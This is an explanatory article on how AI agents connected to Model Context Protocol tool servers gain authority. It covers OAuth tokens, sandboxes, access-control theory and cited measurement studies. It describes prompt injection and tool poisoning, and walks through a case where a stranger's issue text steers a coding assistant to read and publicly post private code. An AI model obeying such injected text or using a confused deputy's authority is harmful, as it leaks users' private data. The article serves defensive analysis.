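# How AI agents gain authority through third-party tool servers

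## What does an agent gain when it connects to a tool server?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called the *host*, that can act on the model's output. The model only produces text. When part of that text has the form of a request, such as to open a file, search a database or post a message, the host carries it out and returns the result to the model. Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and many desktop chat applications are hosts.

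Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and outside system, so M models and N systems needed about M × N connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's security problems, describes this as the bottleneck that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed after it appeared in late 2024. MCP is a common format for requests and replies. Anyone can write a *tool server*, a program that offers operations in that format, and any host that supports MCP can use it. According to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software libraries were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The standard is plainly in wide use, but the figure is a poor guide to the number of users because automated builds account for an unknown share of the downloads.

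An agent that connects to a tool server can do new things through code that somebody else wrote and often runs. Text from the server also goes into the model's input, where it can change what the model does next, including what it does with other servers.

### One tool call from start to finish

When a user adds a weather server to a host, the host creates a *client*, a component that handles the connection to that server alone. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an entry for each operation it offers. Each entry contains a name such as `get_weather`, a prose description, and a schema that specifies the operation's arguments (here, a city name or zip code).

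The host does the same with every other server and, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, combines the lists into one registry for the model. In the simplest case, all the names and descriptions go into the model's *context*, the text it works from when it writes its next output. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions only when needed.

Now the user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The model writes a structured request to call `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The request has no effect until the host acts on it. The host intercepts it, finds the client for the weather server and has that client send a `tools/call` message. The server runs its own code, which may query a forecasting service that the user has never heard of, and returns "72°F, partly cloudy." The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model either answers the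 user or proposes another call.

The server's author writes the tool descriptions, and no step in this exchange checks them against the tools' code. The server can also add, change or remove tools after the user connects it. A host that has subscribed to these changes will refresh its registry, so the tools in use may later differ from the ones the user reviewed at first.

Whether a person approves the call depends on the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that covers these messages, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without further input from the user. The page adds that there "should" always be a human able to refuse a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that runs every call without asking the user still conforms.

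Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A weather server, for example, receives "New York" but not the user's reasons for going there. However, the host keeps the full history, and the model works from it. A result from one server is in the same context as the descriptions from all the others, and the model can copy text from that result into the arguments of its next call to any connected server. The separation between servers therefore depends on what the host lets through and what the model writes.

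### Local and remote servers

A *local* server runs on the user's own machine. The host launches it as a subprocess, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies, and the two exchange messages over the program's standard input and output. Unless the host puts it in a sandbox (a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network), a local server runs with the same privileges as the host's client, which are normally the user's. A local weather server could then open the user's documents even though no tool on its list does so, because the list describes what the model may ask for and doesn't limit what the program can do.

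For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any host with one-click installation to show the exact command and get explicit approval before running it. It recommends the sandbox but does not require it.

A *remote* server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the web. Sentry, for example, runs the official server for its error-tracking service on its own platform. A remote server cannot open files on the user's laptop; it gets what the host sends it. But its operator can change the code at any time without the user installing anything. One remote server also typically serves many users, so it may be able to act on many people's accounts.

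Local and remote servers also get their credentials differently. A local server takes them from its environment, usually as keys the user has stored in the machine's settings. Remote servers can use MCP's OAuth-based authorization scheme, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional.

### Tokens, scopes and injected instructions

OAuth, a standard much older than MCP, lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service without handing over a password. When the client first contacts a protected server, the server rejects the request and directs the client to an *authorization server*. The host opens a browser window where the user logs in and approves access, and the authorization server issues an *access token*, a string that the client attaches to every later request. Anyone who holds this bearer token can use it until it expires. Its *scopes*,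 labels such as `files:read`, set the kinds of operation it covers. The authorization server issues each token for one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. Scopes tend to grow, however. If a call needs `files:write` and the token lacks it, the client can request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. If the server's first rejection lists no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The user can still decline, but a scope limits only the kind of operation, so a token with `files:write` also permits edits that the user never asked for.

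*Prompt injection* exploits the fact that the user's request, the host's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as one long input. Hosts mark which part is which, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page, but the marking doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the parts differently. Someone who can get text into that input can therefore include an instruction, and the model may follow it. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs as places where attackers have put such instructions. A tool's own description is another, and injection there is called *tool poisoning*. The attacker needs no account with the host and no password, because the agent only has to read something the attacker wrote.

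### The protocol since July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a version of MCP that removes protocol-level sessions. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that under the previous version, a client opened each connection with a handshake, received a session number and then had to send later requests to the machine that held that session. Now every request carries the protocol version, the features the client supports and, if the server requires one, a token, so any copy of the server can answer it.

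A server that has to keep track of something across calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. The specification calls these identifiers handles and warns that, where the server authenticates its callers, "a handle is a name, not a capability". The server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. If the server doesn't authenticate callers, it can check only the handle, so anyone who learns the handle can use the basket.

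The release also tightened parts of the OAuth procedure. It did not change the steps of a tool call described above, and tool descriptions and results still enter the model's context the same way.

### Permission, authority and ambient authority

In that warning and here, "capability" has its old computer-security meaning of an unforgeable reference or token that both names a resource and permits its use. It doesn't mean a model's skill, or the optional features that a client or server supports, which MCP's documents also call capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) contrasts capabilities with the more familiar arrangement in which names and rights are separate. On most computers, any program can write down a file's name, and the system checks separately whether the program may open it. Some researchers would build agents on capabilities instead.

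A *permission* is an operation that a party may perform directly, while *authority* is every effect that the party can bring about, directly or through others. A standard example comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. Alice has permission to read a file and to send Bob messages, but Bob doesn't have permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file without the permission.

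Bob's authority thus depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour. If Alice were discreet, Bob could read nothing with the same permissions. A table of permissions therefore gives at most an outer bound on what Bob can bring about, which is what could happen if everyone on the path cooperated. Usage varies. Miller, Yee and Shapiro use "authority" for plain access to a resource, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of "permission" and "authority".

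The computer scientist Alan Karp (2026) gave a shorter example on a mailing list in August. Suppose a program has permission only to call a certain service. If each call causes the service to change a database record, the program has authority over that record, though it never touches the database itself. Likewise, an agent has permission to send a `tools/call` message, and its authority includes whatever the server does on receiving it.

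*Ambient authority* is authority that applies to whatever a program does, without anyone naming it for the particular request. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the problem with two ways of copying a file on a Unix system. In the first, the user gives the copying program `cp` two file names. Because `cp` has to open the files itself and the user could type any names, it must run with the power to open every file that the user can open. In the second, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the program `cat` only the open connections. Those connections are all `cat` needs, although on today's systems it still runs with the user's full authority. Solitaire needs only a window and somewhere to save the game, but it also runs with enough authority to go through the user's email.

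Many tool servers work like `cp`. The model supplies a name, such as a repository's, and the server looks it up using a token that covers all of the user's repositories. The token works no matter whose words led the model to supply that name. A program is called a *confused deputy* when it is led in this way to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

### A coding assistant with three servers

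The example used throughout is invented but ordinary. A developer maintains a public software library and also works on her company's private code. She uses a coding assistant whose only tools come from three remote servers. The first reads issues from the library's public tracker, where anyone may report a bug. The second reads and edits the private repository with an OAuth token that she approved. The third posts public comments under her name. She asks the assistant to go through the week's new issues, check whether the private code has the same bugs, and reply to the people who reported them.

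| Party | May do directly | May not do directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Read and edit the private code; read issues; post comments; add or remove servers | – |
| The assistant (host and model) | Call any tool on the three lists; read every result | Reach the code or the tracker except through a server |
| Issue-tracker server | Fetch public issues; return text to the host | Read private code; post comments |
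| Repository server | Read and edit whatever its token covers | Post comments |
| Comment server | Post public comments in the user's name | Read private code |
| A stranger | Open an issue on the public tracker; read public comments | Call the assistant or any of the servers; read private code |

If one of the servers were local and had no sandbox, its row would also include the files on the developer's laptop.

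Some deployments divide permissions more finely than this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, GitHub's set-up for agent workflows keeps its MCP server read-only, sends write operations through a separate job with its own permission checks, and lets the agent find only the tools on an allowed list.

No server in the developer's set-up can both read the private code and publish anything, but the assistant can do both by calling one server and then another. The stranger only has permission to open an issue and read comments. However, the text of that issue will enter the assistant's context, and the stranger can read the comments the assistant posts. The assistant is in Alice's position and the stranger in Bob's, so whether the stranger has authority to read the private code depends on what the assistant does after reading the issue.

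## How does authority pass from one tool or server to another?

In the developer's set-up, the stranger can learn what the private code contains only if the assistant reads and then posts it. Authority can also pass without the model making such a mistake. A program inherits some authority when it starts, a server may store some for later use, and an approved call can return more than anyone expected.

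### Local servers inherit the user's account

A local server without a sandbox runs with the user's privileges, so it gains her authority over her files when the host launches it. The libraries that the server loads get the same authority because they run inside the same process. The user approved the launch, and the host may also ask her about each tool call. However, the prompt shows her a tool's name and arguments, and her answer does not limit which files the process can open during the call.

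*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when a server's author is honest but careless. An outsider plants text in something the agent reads. The text influences an argument the model passes to a harmless-looking tool, the tool opens a file outside the area it is meant to access, and the contents come back to the model as an ordinary result. If another call then sends the contents out, for example in a public comment, the outsider has read a file on a machine where they have no account. The user may have approved both calls without approving the release of that file.

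The study calls this "filesystem capability laundering", where "capability" means any access to files. For a tool *t*, let Reach(*t*) be all the reads and writes that an outsider could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. Let B(*t*; *d*) be the reads and writes that the tool's description and its deployment *d* justify. The tool launders access if Reach(*t*) includes anything outside B(*t*; *d*).

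It is hard to determine how much access a tool's purpose justifies. A general file manager's purpose justifies reading almost anything, while a tool for one repository should only need to read that repository. Huang and colleagues' software inferred these boundaries from each tool's launch settings, argument schema, description and source code, partly with a language model. They did not measure how accurate the inferred boundaries were.

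A survey of nine registries catalogued 21,097 servers and was able to classify 4,806 local ones. Of these, 2,131 showed some sign of file access, including 787 (16.4% of the 4,806) that the classifier had not put in the file-handling category. The 787 are only a coarse signal, because servers outside that category can have good reason to use files. A memory server, for example, may need to save data to disk.

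The 150 confirmed cases are firmer evidence. For each one, the team planted a fake credential outside the inferred boundary and ran three tests. Without a sandbox, the harmful call had to succeed, which in 136 cases meant returning the planted text exactly. With a sandbox, the harmful call had to fail and an ordinary call still had to work. The team also analysed two flaws in Anthropic's Git server, whose tools accepted locations outside their intended repository. Both flaws now have fixes.

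Huang and colleagues found 150 tools for which a sandbox could block the excess access and leave the normal operation working. They chose these from selected candidates, so the count doesn't show how common such tools are among servers in general. The results also can't be used to calculate a success rate for sandboxes, because a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it. The tests began at the tool call and assumed the agent would make it, so they don't measure how often a model would.

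### Remote servers hold tokens for other services

A remote server often has to use another service. Suppose one company runs the developer's repository server and another hosts the code. The server needs a second credential for the code host because it can't forward the token that her client sent. That token is valid only for the MCP server, and the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from passing such tokens on, partly because the code host's logs would then show the wrong caller.

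Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes one way for an MCP server to get access to another service on a user's behalf. When a tool call requires that access, the server sends the client a web address. The host shows the user the domain and asks whether to open the address. The user logs in to the other service in a browser and approves access for the MCP server. The service then issues tokens to the server, which stores them under the user's identity and uses them for later calls that need them. The July 2026 version of the protocol changed the messages but kept this method.

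The client must never see these tokens, which keeps them out of the model's context and the host's logs. It also means that the host can decide what to ask of the server but can't control what the server does with the token. The login gives the MCP server's operator access it didn't have before to the developer's account at the code host. The operator can then do whatever the token's scopes permit, even when no agent is running.

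The developer approved the server's access but not each use of it, and nobody asks her again if another company buys the operator or an intruder takes over its machines. The code host receives a valid token from a known server in every case. A server with thousands of users can collect thousands of these tokens, which makes vendors that store them worth breaking into.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers on the internet, 2,428 of them protected by OAuth. The researchers could test the whole login procedure on 119, and 81 of those (68%) also acted as OAuth clients to an outside service. The 119 are a narrow selection, because the researchers kept only servers that let any client register itself automatically and had to drop 316 because of strict enterprise access controls.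 The share among company-internal servers could be quite different.

Zhou and colleagues looked at whether an outsider could get past the login on 119 servers. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server, and many of them could let an attacker take over a linked account. The study assumed that the servers themselves were not compromised, so its results don't cover the risk from a dishonest or hacked operator.

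Another 3,233 of the live servers had no login. Most of those the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-records server, meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Callers didn't need their own permission to access the database, because the server used its own permission to answer their queries.

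### Text from one server steers calls to another

The developer's issue-tracker server has no permission to read the private code, but its text enters the model's context alongside the repository server's tools. If the model follows an instruction in that text to read the code, it will call the repository server. That server receives a well-formed request from the developer's client with her valid token, and nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from the issue tracker.

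In this way, the tracker's operator, or anyone whose text the tracker returns, can gain some of the developer's authority over her code. She approved each connection separately, and the host may have asked her about the call to the repository. But nobody approved letting the tracker's output influence that call, and no MCP message records that influence.

In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot argued that this is a fault in the specification, which individual server authors could not fix however careful they were. The December 2024 version they examined defined no isolation boundary between servers, and the model's context mixed the output of all of them without recording which server produced each piece. They named two further weaknesses. Servers declare their own features, and the client cannot verify what they declare. *Sampling*, which lets a server ask the host's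 model to complete some text, also let a server submit text in the user's role, and none of the three hosts they examined showed the user where that text came from.

They accept that mixing is also what makes a set of tools useful. An agent that reads a configuration file through one server and then queries a database through another has to carry text between them. But they object that users never explicitly consent to the mixing and that the specification gives users no way to set a policy against it.

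Maloyan and Namiot compared three rules to find out how much isolation would hinder the agent. Under each rule, they recorded how many cross-server attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction (the MCP default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must authorize it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
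| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halves the attackers' success and lowers task completion by about seven percentage points. A ban stops most of the remaining attacks, but the agent completes about a third fewer tasks than it would with no restriction. The result in the middle row depends on users reading each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that people who see many prompts may get into the habit of clicking "Allow". A standing instruction to the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, lowering attack success from 61.3% to 47.2%.

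The paper also proposes AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol that by default asks the user before data crosses between servers. It reports 87.4% task completion for the extension in one place and a cross-server attack rate of 8.7% in another, but in the table those figures belong to different rules, so a designer should not expect to get both at once.

The wider set of experiments used 847 attack scenarios. Most were adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two earlier collections of tests for injected instructions, and 137 were new. The experiments tested three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and used five servers, one of them built to be hostile. When the attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time if it was the only one connected and 78.3% if five were connected. That fits the argument, since each additional server gives the hostile one more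 authority to use.

Maloyan and Namiot also ran the attacks against the same tools connected by direct function calls, without MCP. Cross-server attacks then succeeded 19.7% of the time instead of 61.3%, a difference Maloyan and Namiot attribute to MCP's architecture. That explanation is less convincing, because tools that a developer wires in directly normally share one context too, and the experiments did not isolate which feature of MCP made the attacks more successful. The 19.7% success rate does show that one tool's output can steer another without MCP. All three models date from 2024, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current agents.

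The specification has since changed. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for combining context from different servers and controlling how the servers interact, but it does not specify which flows the host should stop. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates sampling. Attacks through sampling had succeeded 67.2% of the time, the highest rate among the four types of attack that Maloyan and Namiot compared. New software should not adopt the feature, though it will keep working for at least twelve months, and a server can now make a sampling request only in reply to a call from the client.

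Authority can spread through a shared context without an attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain of delegation in which two agents fetch data from different sources and a third combines the results for the user. Even if each fetch is permitted, the combination may reveal something that neither source would reveal alone. Somebody has to decide whether the user may see the combined result, because checks on the separate fetches don't settle that.

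### A permitted call returns new authority

Some tools give an agent authority it did not have before. Through a cloud provider's tool server, an agent might order a machine, open an account, obtain a credential or start another agent, each with its own permissions. Existing checks can determine whether the agent may place an order, but not whether the task may use what the provider delivers. Zhu and Wang (September 2026) call this missing control the "post-fulfillment activation gap" in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*.

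Suppose an agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated machine with read-only access. The agent is entitled to call the provider, the price is right, the order matches the buyer's signed instructions, and the receipt confirms delivery. But the machine that arrives carries an administrator credential and can act on outside networks. The administrator rights belonged to the provider's customer, who gave the agent only twenty dollars and an order for a restricted machine. The agent now has those rights, and so does anyone who can steer it, even though nobody approved the use of a machine with them.

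An ordinary MCP set-up would have no pause in which to do so, because the tool's result goes straight to the model, including any credential in it.

Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps:

1. *Propose.* The agent asks for a resource, and the system authorizes the intended acquisition.
2. *Reserve.* The system sets aside the money or quota that the acquisition will use up.
3. *Dispatch.* The request goes to the provider.
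4. *Quarantine.* Whatever comes back goes into a vault that the agent cannot open.
5. *Resolve.* A separate component reads the provider's own records to establish what the resource can actually do. It does not rely on the product description.
6. *Activate.* The system makes a new decision about whether the task may have these powers in addition to everything it already holds.

The agent receives a handle only after activation, and it never gets the underlying credential. Each use goes through a *broker*, a program that rechecks the current rules and issues a permit for that one action. If the provider's records leave some power unclear, the system must either assume a safe upper limit for it or keep the resource in quarantine.

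The activation decision must cover all of the task's resources together, because some rules concern combinations. Zhu and Wang give the example of a rule that a party may hold a right to read sensitive data or a right to publish, but not both. A system that checked each right separately would allow both. The developer's assistant, which can read private code and post public comments, has the combination that this rule would forbid.

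Spending limits don't catch such cases either. In another example, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when the task allows only one, without spending any of the budget. In a third, the agent gets a refund for a credential that still works. Zhu and Wang's design therefore keeps counting the credential against the task's limits until the provider's evidence shows that nobody can use it.

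They also prove that better transaction records could not close the gap. Let *z* be the full record: the caller, the service called, the amount, the scope, the buyer's instructions, the declared item and the receipt. Suppose that two deliveries can produce the same *z*, one a read-only machine and the other a machine with administrator rights, and that the task is allowed only the read-only one. A check based only on *z* must give the same answer for both, so it either admits the administrator machine or blocks the read-only one. No such check can therefore be both sound (it never admits what the rules forbid) and complete (it never refuses what they allow).

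The proof depends on the premise that identical records can accompany different deliveries. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a provider can make this premise false by guaranteeing an upper limit on each product's rights. Existing cloud controls also cover part of the problem. Amazon's cloud requires separate permissions to launch a machine and to attach a particular role (a set of rights) to it, and Google's has a similar rule for the identities attached to resources. An agent that could launch machines there but not attach the administrator role could not obtain the machine in the example. Zhu and Wang want a rule that works the same way across providers and covers free accounts and new agents as well as machines.

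Zhu and Wang's main test used 60 constructed scenarios covering paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Their system accepted all 20 harmless scenarios and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker reached the same decision on each. Six simpler checks, each limited to facts such as the amount or the OAuth scope, accepted all 60 because the researchers had built every scenario to satisfy them. That result illustrates the proof, but it can't be used to estimate how often real payment or login systems fail.

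In the first of two further tests with real software, components of the Codex and Gemini command-line agents made 54 scripted calls to local MCP servers, and all went through as expected. In the second, Zhu and Wang fed 18 of the recorded calls into a pipeline that could start containers (isolated environments for running programs) on the same machine. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized request to start a container. No language model chose a tool in either test, and neither involved a remote server, cloud provider or production system. The tests show that the design can be built and that it behaves as intended on cases its designers wrote. They did not measure how often agents acquire more authority than they should.

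The safety proofs for the design depend on eleven assumptions. The most demanding is that every acquisition, delivery and later use passes through the broker. The test set-up excluded general shell commands and direct network access, which coding agents commonly have and could use to bypass the broker. Another assumption is that the system can get trustworthy facts about what the provider delivered. Zhu and Wang checked 32 items from public sources, including the specifications of MCP and three other protocols, for the 39 facts that their activation decision uses. In 1,230 of the 1,248 pairings of an item with a fact, the item did not supply the fact. No item supplied all 39, so anyone deploying the design would have to obtain most of the facts from providers or work them out separately.

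## Can one work out in advance what an agent could come to do?

The developer approves each of her three servers separately, but she would need to know what they could do together. Computer scientists faced a similar question about operating systems in the 1970s, when many users had begun to share one machine's files and programs. They asked who might end up with a right if one user gave it to another. Their answers still define what anyone can calculate about an agent before it runs.

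### The access matrix

An *access matrix* is a table of who may do what. Each row is a *subject*, an active party such as a user or a running program, and each column is an *object*, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as read, write or own.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added rules for how the table changes. Each system in the model has a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then carries out a short list of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a process called Sam creates a file named Data and becomes its owner. As the owner, Sam can then give another process, Joe, the right to read the file.

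A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since Sam wanted Joe to read the file. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could leak a given right. To apply this question to his file, Sam would remove himself and everyone he trusts from the matrix, then ask whether the remaining subjects could leak the right.

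### Why no method works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is *undecidable*, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting matrix. They proved this by showing that an access matrix can simulate a computer.

A Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. Its rules have the form "in state *q*, reading X, write Y, move one cell left and go to state *p*". No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

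The proof imitates the machine by representing each tape cell as a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell contains X, its subject has a right called X to itself. The subject for the cell under the head also has a second right to itself, named after the machine's current state.

Suppose the head is on the second cell, which contains X, and the machine is in state *q*. The command for the rule above checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has the rights *q* and X. It then deletes those two rights and gives Y to the second subject and *p* to the first. If the head moves right past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

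The system therefore leaks the right named after the final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system would also decide whether any given machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

The imitation works only if commands can create an unlimited number of new subjects. Without commands that create things, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a program could in principle try them all. But Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is then *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Known methods for such problems can take exponentially long.

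It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to programming languages, where no general test can determine whether a grammar is ambiguous, yet designers can prove that a particular language's grammar is not. They also found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which every command performs only one step. Such systems are too limited to be realistic, because creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two steps. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a proof about these one-step systems and a mapping between two versions of the safety question. They reported no error in the undecidability theorem.

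### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* avoids the problem by fixing the commands. It represents the matrix as a graph, with an arrow from *x* to *y* labelled with the rights that *x* has to *y*. Two of these rights, *take* and *grant*, control how the others spread. A subject *x* can change the graph in four ways:

- **Take:** if *x* has the take right to *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has.
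- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right to *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up its own rights.

In *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, Lipton and Snyder (1977) found a simple condition for when *p* can obtain a right to *q* in a graph that contains only subjects. A subject must already have the right, and a chain of take or grant arrows must connect *p* to that subject. The arrows can point either way.

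If both parties cooperate, a grant right lets rights move in either direction, even though it seems to allow only one. Suppose Ann has the grant right to Carl, and Carl can read a file. Ann can give Carl rights but can't take any from him directly. However, she can create an empty object, keep the take right to it, and give Carl the grant right to it. Carl then grants the object his right to read the file, and Ann takes that right from the object.

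Objects can't apply the rules, so a chain that runs through them can pass rights only if its arrows follow certain patterns. For example, two subjects can exchange rights if take arrows lead inwards from both and meet at a single grant arrow. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) covers graphs that contain both subjects and objects.

In both cases the answer depends only on paths in the starting graph. A program can search for them in time proportional to the total number of vertices (subjects and objects) and arrows, without simulating future changes, even though subjects can create any number of new vertices. This works only for systems that fit the four rules. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concluded that the model could be used to find security flaws in existing systems, but only after some extensions.

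These results assume that everyone helps. In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) asked what happens when the owners of a right refuse to grant it to anyone. A thief can still get the right by obtaining the take right to one of the owners. Snyder let owners contribute to a theft in other ways, because an owner "could be duped into participating".

### Information can move when rights do not

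A user who can't get the right to read a file may still get a copy, as Bob did from Alice in Miller and Shapiro's example. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) uses the term *de facto* acquisition for this. In *de jure* acquisition, the user gets the right itself.

They added four rules to the take-grant model. Each one draws a dashed arrow to show that *x* could read what *z* has:

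| Rule | When it applies | Who must be active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post | *z* writes to *y*, and *x* reads *y* | *x* and *z* |
| Pass | *y* reads *z* and writes to *x* | *y* |
| Spy | *x* reads *y*, and *y* reads *z* | *x* and *y* |
| Find | *z* writes to *y*, and *y* writes to *x* | *y* and *z* |

Later steps can treat a dashed arrow as a read arrow, so short transfers combine into long ones. Two adjacent files block a chain, because neither can act. Bishop and Snyder proved that a program can find all such transfers between two given parties in linear time, including those that also need take and grant steps.

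### The coding assistant as a graph

Nobody gives the stranger a right to the developer's private code. If the developer's servers and their scopes stay the same during the task, the stranger never gets that right, so the 1976 safety question is easy to answer. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) makes the same argument for agents that negotiate over shared data. If an agent can't change the stored permissions, the question becomes decidable, and the answer is no by construction. But the paper says this result "asserts nothing about influence". When it tested the influence channel without a filter, 75 of 90 single edits changed authorizations or duties.

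For the coding assistant, it is therefore useful to ask how information and influence can spread while the permissions stay fixed. The graph's arrows show the direct permissions from the earlier table. The stranger can write issues and read public comments, the assistant can write requests to all three servers and read their replies, and each server can access only its own material.

Under Bishop and Snyder's rules, the stranger could come to read the private code in four steps. The comment server writes comments that the stranger reads, so by the post rule the stranger could read whatever that server has. The assistant writes to the comment server, so by a second use of the post rule the stranger could also read whatever the assistant has. The assistant reads the repository server's replies, and that server reads the code, so by two uses of the spy rule the stranger could read the code too.

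This path doesn't involve the stranger's issue at all. It would exist even if the stranger only read comments and the assistant quoted private code by mistake. To include prompt injection, the graph needs another rule: *whoever writes text that the agent reads may influence any call that the agent can make.*

The *closure* is everything that follows from the direct permissions when one applies the rules until they add nothing new. The stranger's text reaches the assistant through the tracker server, so the stranger may influence the assistant's calls. Those calls can read the private code, edit it, and post comments that contain it. The stranger can read the comments and so may also read the code, after which applying the rules again adds nothing.

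| Effect | Does the stranger have permission? | Is it within the stranger's possible authority? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open an issue | Yes | Yes |
| Read public comments | Yes | Yes |
| Post a comment in the developer's name | No | Yes |
| Read the private code | No | Yes |
| Edit the private code | No | Yes |
| Read files on the developer's laptop | No | No, because all three servers are remote |
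| Connect another server | No | No, because only the developer can do so |

The developer can also use the graph to compare set-ups. If she gives the repository server a read-only token, the stranger can no longer cause edits. If she disconnects the comment server instead, the stranger can still cause edits but has no path in this graph for reading the code.

The influence rule also applies between servers. Each server's replies may affect the assistant's calls to every other server, so *n* servers that share a context give *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs in which the first may influence the second. The developer's three servers give 6 pairs, and ten would give 90. Users approve connections one at a time, but approving an eleventh server would add 20 pairs, so the number of possible influences grows much faster than the number of approvals. Some pairs are more dangerous than others. For instance,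 the comment server's influence over the tracker server can at worst make the assistant fetch public issues that it didn't need.

### What the calculation overstates and what it misses

The closure assumes that every party will do whatever helps the transfer. Bishop and Snyder thought this assumption might be prudent but was perhaps not very realistic. An influence that is possible under this assumption may still be unlikely. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, for example, nearly two in five cross-server attacks failed even when nothing restricted the flow of data.

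Bishop and Snyder suggested counting the parties that must cooperate, since a large conspiracy should be harder to organize than a small one. That measure works poorly for agents. For the private code to reach the stranger, the repository server, the assistant and the comment server must all act, but both servers would be operating normally, and only the assistant would have to do something the developer didn't want.

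Predicting what an agent *will* do is harder than calculating what it *could* do. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can always predict whether a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If context, values and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, much as the 1976 safety question does without create commands. They also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

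No method can predict exactly what every agent will do on every input. An upper bound on an agent's authority doesn't require such a prediction, though, and repeated tests can estimate how often a particular attack works. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, therefore goes too far when it concludes from a similar argument that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand.

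A more serious problem is that an upper bound holds only if the graph contains every relevant arrow. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out that one MCP tool may use another's output in a workflow that the model or user puts together. An analyst who reads each server's code separately can miss that connection. The influence rule accounts for such connections by assuming every server may affect every other, but it can't add permissions the analyst doesn't know about. A remote server may hold tokens for other services, and its operator can change its code or tools after the calculation. An agent may also acquire new resources during the task, as in Zhu and Wang's examples.

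An analyst could allow for this by assuming that an unknown server can do anything, but the closure would then include almost every effect, making the result safe but not very informative. Formal tools have the same difficulty. *AGENTCAP* (2026) mentions that Doshi and colleagues analyzed an extended MCP interface, but their analysis covered only a bounded model.

### Enforcing a limit instead of predicting behaviour

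Another approach is to decide which effects a task may have and to block everything else while the agent runs. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) work out what such a system could guarantee. Before the agent starts, it receives a *grant*, a signed list of permitted effects such as "send the summary to Alice". Every tool call has an *effect contract*, a signed list of everything the call might cause, including effects on other services. A *reference monitor*, a check outside the model that every protected action must pass, allows a call only if the grant covers everything in its contract.

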